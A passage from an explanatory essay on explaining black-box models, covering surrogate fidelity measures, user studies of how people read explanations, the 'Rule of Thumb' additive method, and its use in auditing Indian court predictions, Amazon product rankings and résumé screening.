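If high fidelity reliably meant that a surrogate had found the right features, analysts could skip both kinds of test and report the fit. The recovery tests on reviews, hand-built networks and the heart-disease model cannot show whether it does, because the researchers do not report the surrogates' fidelity alongside their recovery results. In the S-LIME experiment, which reports both, the method with the closer fit also found more of the features. But the black box was a logistic regression, which is additive apart from the final conversion to a probability, so a surrogate that fits it closely is unlikely to choose the wrong features.

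Some measures of fidelity can give a bad explanation a high score. *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera, 2022) defines local fidelity as 1 minus the average distance between the surrogate's probabilities and the black box's, with distance scaled to a maximum of 1. Over the four masks of Model 2, the surrogate with weights of 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.83, although its weight for the second feature has the wrong sign, and a constant surrogate scores 0.80.

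With R², too, a surrogate can fit poorly yet identify the right features, or fit well yet miss them. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 only if ten features are all present. Least squares over all 1,024 masks gives the ten features equal positive weights, so it identifies all ten, but its R² is only 0.01. If the analyst leaves out the complete input, a surrogate with ten weights of zero fits the other 1,023 masks exactly but identifies none of the features.

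## Evidence from people and from audits in use

Anyone who limits the number of weights in an explanation assumes that people understand short explanations better than long ones. To test this, researchers have to define understanding, and they have measured whether people like an explanation and whether it helps them predict the model's output or make better decisions. Studies from 2016 to 2020 show that an explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

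### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, directly tested the effect of the number of features. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression. The model had either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The coefficients were the model itself, so they explained it with perfect fidelity. All but one of the apartments had the same rounded prediction in every group, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

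In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the real price. One group had no model and only estimated prices. Those who saw two coefficients were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results.

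The number of features is therefore a reasonable stand-in for how easily people can predict the output of a model they can see. The experiments compared only two features with eight, so they don't show where in that range an analyst should set LIME's limit K.

### Liking an explanation

People can also like an explanation that makes them worse at predicting the model. In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019) asked people to imagine buying a house with the help of a classifier that labels houses as high or low in value. Each house had five features. Some predictions came with a bar chart of feature importance from a local linear surrogate, some with similar houses from the training data, some with both and some with neither. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5, then said what the classifier would predict for another, similar house. Of the 114 people recruited, 86 passed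 the attention checks.

| Explanation | "I understand the prediction" | Enough information | More confident | Score for predicting the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.52 | 8.40 |
| Bar chart | 3.92 | 3.76 | 3.68 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 4.02 | 3.98 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 4.10 | 3.98 | 8.56 |

The scores in the last column are apparently out of ten, since each person saw forty houses and there were four kinds of explanation. People rated the bar chart better than having no explanation on all three ratings in the table, but it significantly lowered their ability to predict the classifier. None of the other differences in the last column was significant.

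The chart's design may be partly responsible. It showed the absolute size of each feature's contribution, so a reader couldn't tell whether a larger value would raise or lower the prediction. Participants also said it was hard to work out which value of a feature would change the prediction. The apartment model's coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom lets people calculate how the prediction changes, but a bar of relative importance doesn't. Low fidelity may also have contributed. Adhikari and colleagues tested their surrogates' fidelity on other datasets and classifiers, so those tests don't rule it out.

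### Following the model and catching its mistakes

In the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants pricing ordinary apartments would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. They understood a two-feature model with visible coefficients better than an eight-feature model they couldn't see inside, but their estimates were about as far from the predictions of each. In the first experiment, the distances were similar even though people said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model (by 0.25 on a five-point scale).

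The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far the model changed their minds. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the final estimate, the weight of advice is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who revises an estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

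Seeing the coefficients could even do harm. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, so they may have already noticed the strange layout.

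A fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, tested whether the coefficients distracted people from unusual cases. Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people shown the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who weren't. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and for them the coefficients made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's details until someone asks for them.

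The participants were laypeople using one kind of model for one task, so a trained loan officer might behave differently. The experiments also showed people a complete model, whereas LIME shows separate weights for each prediction. Still, the two-feature model was as short and faithful as an explanation could be, and it didn't lead to better price estimates than the alternatives.

### Deciding whether to trust a classifier

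Explanations helped more when people had to judge a whole classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two versions of the newsgroup classifier that had learned from words such as "Posting". The original was 94.0% accurate on test posts but only 57.3% accurate on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism. The other version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words from the data, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would therefore have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

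The workers saw up to six documents, with explanations of up to six words for each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The explanations came from LIME or from greedy word removal. The researchers picked the documents at random or with a procedure that covers as many important words as possible. There were 100 workers in each of the four settings, and in all of them the workers were good at identifying the better classifier. LIME did better than greedy removal, and the covering procedure did better than random choice. No group judged the classifiers from documents and predictions alone, so we don't know how much the explanations helped.

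In a second study, workers repaired the worse classifier by marking words it should not use. Ten people each marked words in ten explained documents, and the researchers retrained the classifier without each person's marked words, which produced ten new classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. With the covering procedure, each chain of three people removed about 200 words in under 11 minutes. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know about this test.

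The fault was visible in the explanation, so these workers could succeed without understanding the classifier in detail. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. By contrast, a high price per bathroom looks sensible until somebody notices that the apartment has only one bedroom.

In the best-known of these studies, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. All of the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing explanations.

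| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students clearly learned what the classifier was using. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because there was no control group and no good classifier for comparison. Being asked the same question twice may have made some students suspicious, and explanations might also lower trust in a trustworthy classifier.

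### Data scientists and their tools

Training doesn't reliably prevent misreading. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more to see whether two tools helped them find common problems in building and evaluating models. The tools were the SHAP software package and InterpretML's version of a generalised additive model, which consists of curves like those of the heart-disease model in the last section. The researchers found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

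People have misread the curves of additive models, and better fidelity could not have prevented this because the curves are the model itself. Similarly, a more accurate surrogate doesn't help a reader who misunderstands what a weight means.

### When two methods disagree

Even a careful reader can be stuck when two methods give opposite answers. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a random forest that predicts diabetes. For a 30-year-old with a glucose level of 99, the forest predicted a probability of 0.235. Under both SHAP and the paper's own method, also called Rule of Thumb, glucose lowered the prediction most. Age raised the prediction under SHAP but lowered it under Rule of Thumb.

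Both results can be right because the methods measure different things. SHAP measures how the forest's output changes when we replace the person's age with other values. Rule of Thumb measures how much our guess about the forest's output should change when we learn that the person is 30. If 30-year-olds in the data tend to have low scores for other reasons, such as lower glucose, the Rule of Thumb value can be negative even when the SHAP value is positive.

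Somebody who runs only one method will never see such a conflict. Rawal and colleagues searched for scientific articles that use explanations of models to propose hypotheses about nature. Of the 1,151 articles their search returned, they confirmed 56, and 39 of those used SHAP. (The search terms included "SHAP" but named no rival method, so the true share is probably lower.)

### Rule of Thumb

The method fits one additive model to recorded outputs for many inputs, instead of a new surrogate to perturbations of each input. Let C(x) be the black box's recorded output for input x, and let J be the set of features that the additive model is allowed to see. Its estimate is

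C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)), summed over the features j in J.

G is the estimate when no features are visible, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the importance of feature j having the value xⱼ. F leaves the sum unchanged for numerical outputs, and for classification it is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability.

The same functions fⱼ have to work whichever features are visible. During fitting, each feature stays visible with probability p, independently of the others, and the method minimises

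Σₓ Σ_J p^|J| (1 − p)^(d − |J|) · loss(C(x), F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))),

where d is the number of features. The computer doesn't have to try every set J, because it can draw a new random one each time it visits a record. Fitting then takes about as long as fitting an ordinary additive model, and it needs no new queries.

The problem is convex if each fⱼ is a straight line and the loss is the squared error or the usual log loss. For the squared error, we can also see why hiding features helps. If every feature has an average of zero and fⱼ(xⱼ) = aⱼxⱼ, the average loss on one record is

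(C(x) − G − pΣaⱼxⱼ)² + p(1 − p)Σaⱼ²xⱼ².

The second term acts like a ridge penalty. It gives the problem a single solution even when two features are perfectly correlated, provided that every feature varies and p lies strictly between 0 and 1. The log loss may have no minimum if one feature determines every recorded output, because the loss keeps falling as that feature's weight grows. Rawal and colleagues also use a more flexible version that adds bell-shaped curves to the straight lines. This version is not convex if the fit adjusts the position and width of those curves.

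On Model 2, with the four possible inputs recorded equally often, the method estimates 0.55, the average output, when no features are visible. For the input with both features, the importances are 0.2 and −0.15, which bring the estimate to the correct 0.6. These importances are half the weights found earlier because they compare having a feature with the average case, in which it is present half the time.

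### What predicts an output may not change it

Suppose a black box outputs 1 if the first feature is present and 0 if not, and ignores the second. In the records, both features are present half the time and both are absent the other half. With squared error and p = ½, Rule of Thumb gives each feature an importance of 1/3 for the input with both. These scores are reasonable as a guide to prediction, since either feature reveals the output. But removing the second feature would not change the output. LIME or SHAP, with both features absent as the baseline, would give the first feature all the credit.

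A refused customer can't learn from Rule of Thumb whether a higher income would have helped her. This is the method's main limit, and it also underlies Rudin's objection to inferring from COMPAS records that the score uses race. The customer also couldn't run the method on her own, because it needs records of decisions about many other people.

In return, Rule of Thumb avoids unrealistic inputs. Rawal and colleagues tested it on classifiers that use race or gender on realistic inputs but not on artificial ones, like the classifier that misled LIME in the CLIME experiments. Across ten experiments, Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in at least 89% of explanations. LIME and SHAP did so in at most 4% of explanations in nine experiments and in 35% in the other. The test favours Rule of Thumb, though, because the attacks were designed against methods that query artificial inputs.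 Each classifier also applied a simple rule based on the sensitive feature to realistic inputs, which made that feature easy to find in the records.

The paper's diabetes test has a similar problem. Rawal and colleagues transformed a dataset so that age had no correlation with the disease, then trained a classifier on it. Rule of Thumb gave age almost no importance, while LIME and SHAP gave it some. If changing the age changes the classifier's output, the LIME and SHAP explanations of the classifier are correct, although a scientist studying diabetes would prefer the one from Rule of Thumb.

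### Agreement with law students

The paper's main comparison uses a language model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts from the case text. Law students had marked the passages they considered responsible for each judgment. Rawal and colleagues measured how well each method's importances separated marked passages from unmarked ones in 101 cases. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and random importances should score about 0.5. The table also gives the default number of extra queries per explanation.

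| Method | Agreement with the students | Extra queries per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.74 | 500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | needs the model's internals |
| LIME | 0.62 | 5,000 |
| Random importances | 0.47 | 0 |

Using fewer queries matters when each query costs money. Explaining 1,000 predictions with these defaults would take 500,000 queries for SHAP and 5 million for LIME. On a laptop, Rule of Thumb took about 19 minutes to fit and then explained each case almost instantly. SHAP averaged 22 minutes per case, or about 37 hours for all 101 cases.

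The agreement scores are weaker evidence. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference between 0.77 and 0.74, and agreement with people is not the same as fidelity, as Rawal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. For example, the snow detector classified eight of the ten photographs correctly, and people asked to mark the important part of each would have marked the animal. A faithful explanation would highlight the snow instead, so its agreement score would be low.

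The students explained the courts' decisions, so the researchers dropped every case in which the language model had predicted the wrong outcome. In the remaining 502 cases, including the 401 used to fit Rule of Thumb, the model's outputs were identical to the courts' decisions, so fitting the method to the decisions would have given the same result. The high agreement may therefore show that Rule of Thumb found passages that predict how courts decide, whether or not the language model relies on them. In this experiment, the method also represented the text with the language model's own embeddings, which an outsider wouldn't have.

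Rawal and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model available only through an interface, to label 5,000 photographs as cats or dogs. Rule of Thumb matched 97.6% of its labels on new photographs. But GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes except on ambiguous or mislabelled photographs, so any good classifier of cats and dogs would match it about as well.

### Auditing Amazon through a copy

Auditors often can't query a system. According to Rawal and colleagues, the EU's AI Act normally gives market regulators access to a high-risk system's datasets but doesn't let them test the system on new inputs. A common workaround is to train a copy on recorded inputs and outputs, then explain the copy with LIME or SHAP.

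The news organisation The Markup did this in 2021 to investigate Amazon's product rankings. It collected pairs of products that Amazon had listed first and second, and trained a random forest to predict which came first. Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit with five different copies. The table gives each copy's accuracy and how much it relies on four of its seven features. Reliance on a feature means how much it helps to separate the classes in a forest, and the relative size of its coefficient in a regression, so the values are comparable only within a row.

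| Copy | Accuracy | Amazon brand | Product reviews | Sold by Amazon | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Markup's forest | 69% | 0.853 | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| Forest with default settings | 69% | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.082 | 0.233 |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 0.650 | 0.042 | 0.177 | 0.027 |
| Same, lasso penalty | 72% | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, ridge penalty | 69% | 0.587 | 0.032 | 0.245 | 0.018 |

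All five copies rely most on whether the product is one of Amazon's own brands, which supports The Markup's main finding. The ranking of the other features varies from copy to copy, and the SHAP and LIME explanations vary with it. Amazon could therefore dispute any claim about those features by pointing to another copy that is just as accurate. However, there is good reason to reject one of the copies, the default forest, because it relies almost as much on a column of random numbers as on the brand.

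Rule of Thumb also ranked the brand first and often put "sold by Amazon" second. Rawal and colleagues say the copies had hidden the second-place result, but two of the three logistic regressions in the table also rank "sold by Amazon" second. They also say their method needs no copy. It avoids using one model to explain another, but it fits an additive model to predict Amazon's rankings. An auditor still has to choose that model's form and the probability p, and a different choice could change the importances.

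None of these fits can show that Amazon's system uses the brand. Price is not among the seven features, so if the system favoured cheap products and Amazon's own brands were cheap, the brand would predict the ranking even if the system ignored it. Rawal and colleagues argue that competition law does not always require proof of a causal link, so a strong prediction may still be useful to a regulator.

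An auditor can use records from an experiment to learn which features affect an output, as well as which predict it. Rawal and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano to screen résumés for computing jobs, and found that race, gender and political orientation had negligible importance. They checked this by varying names and political orientation on otherwise identical résumés. If such details vary independently of everything else in the résumé, any that help to predict the decision must also affect it. Creating such records requires submitting inputs to the classifier, which an auditor who has only Amazon's past rankings cannot do.
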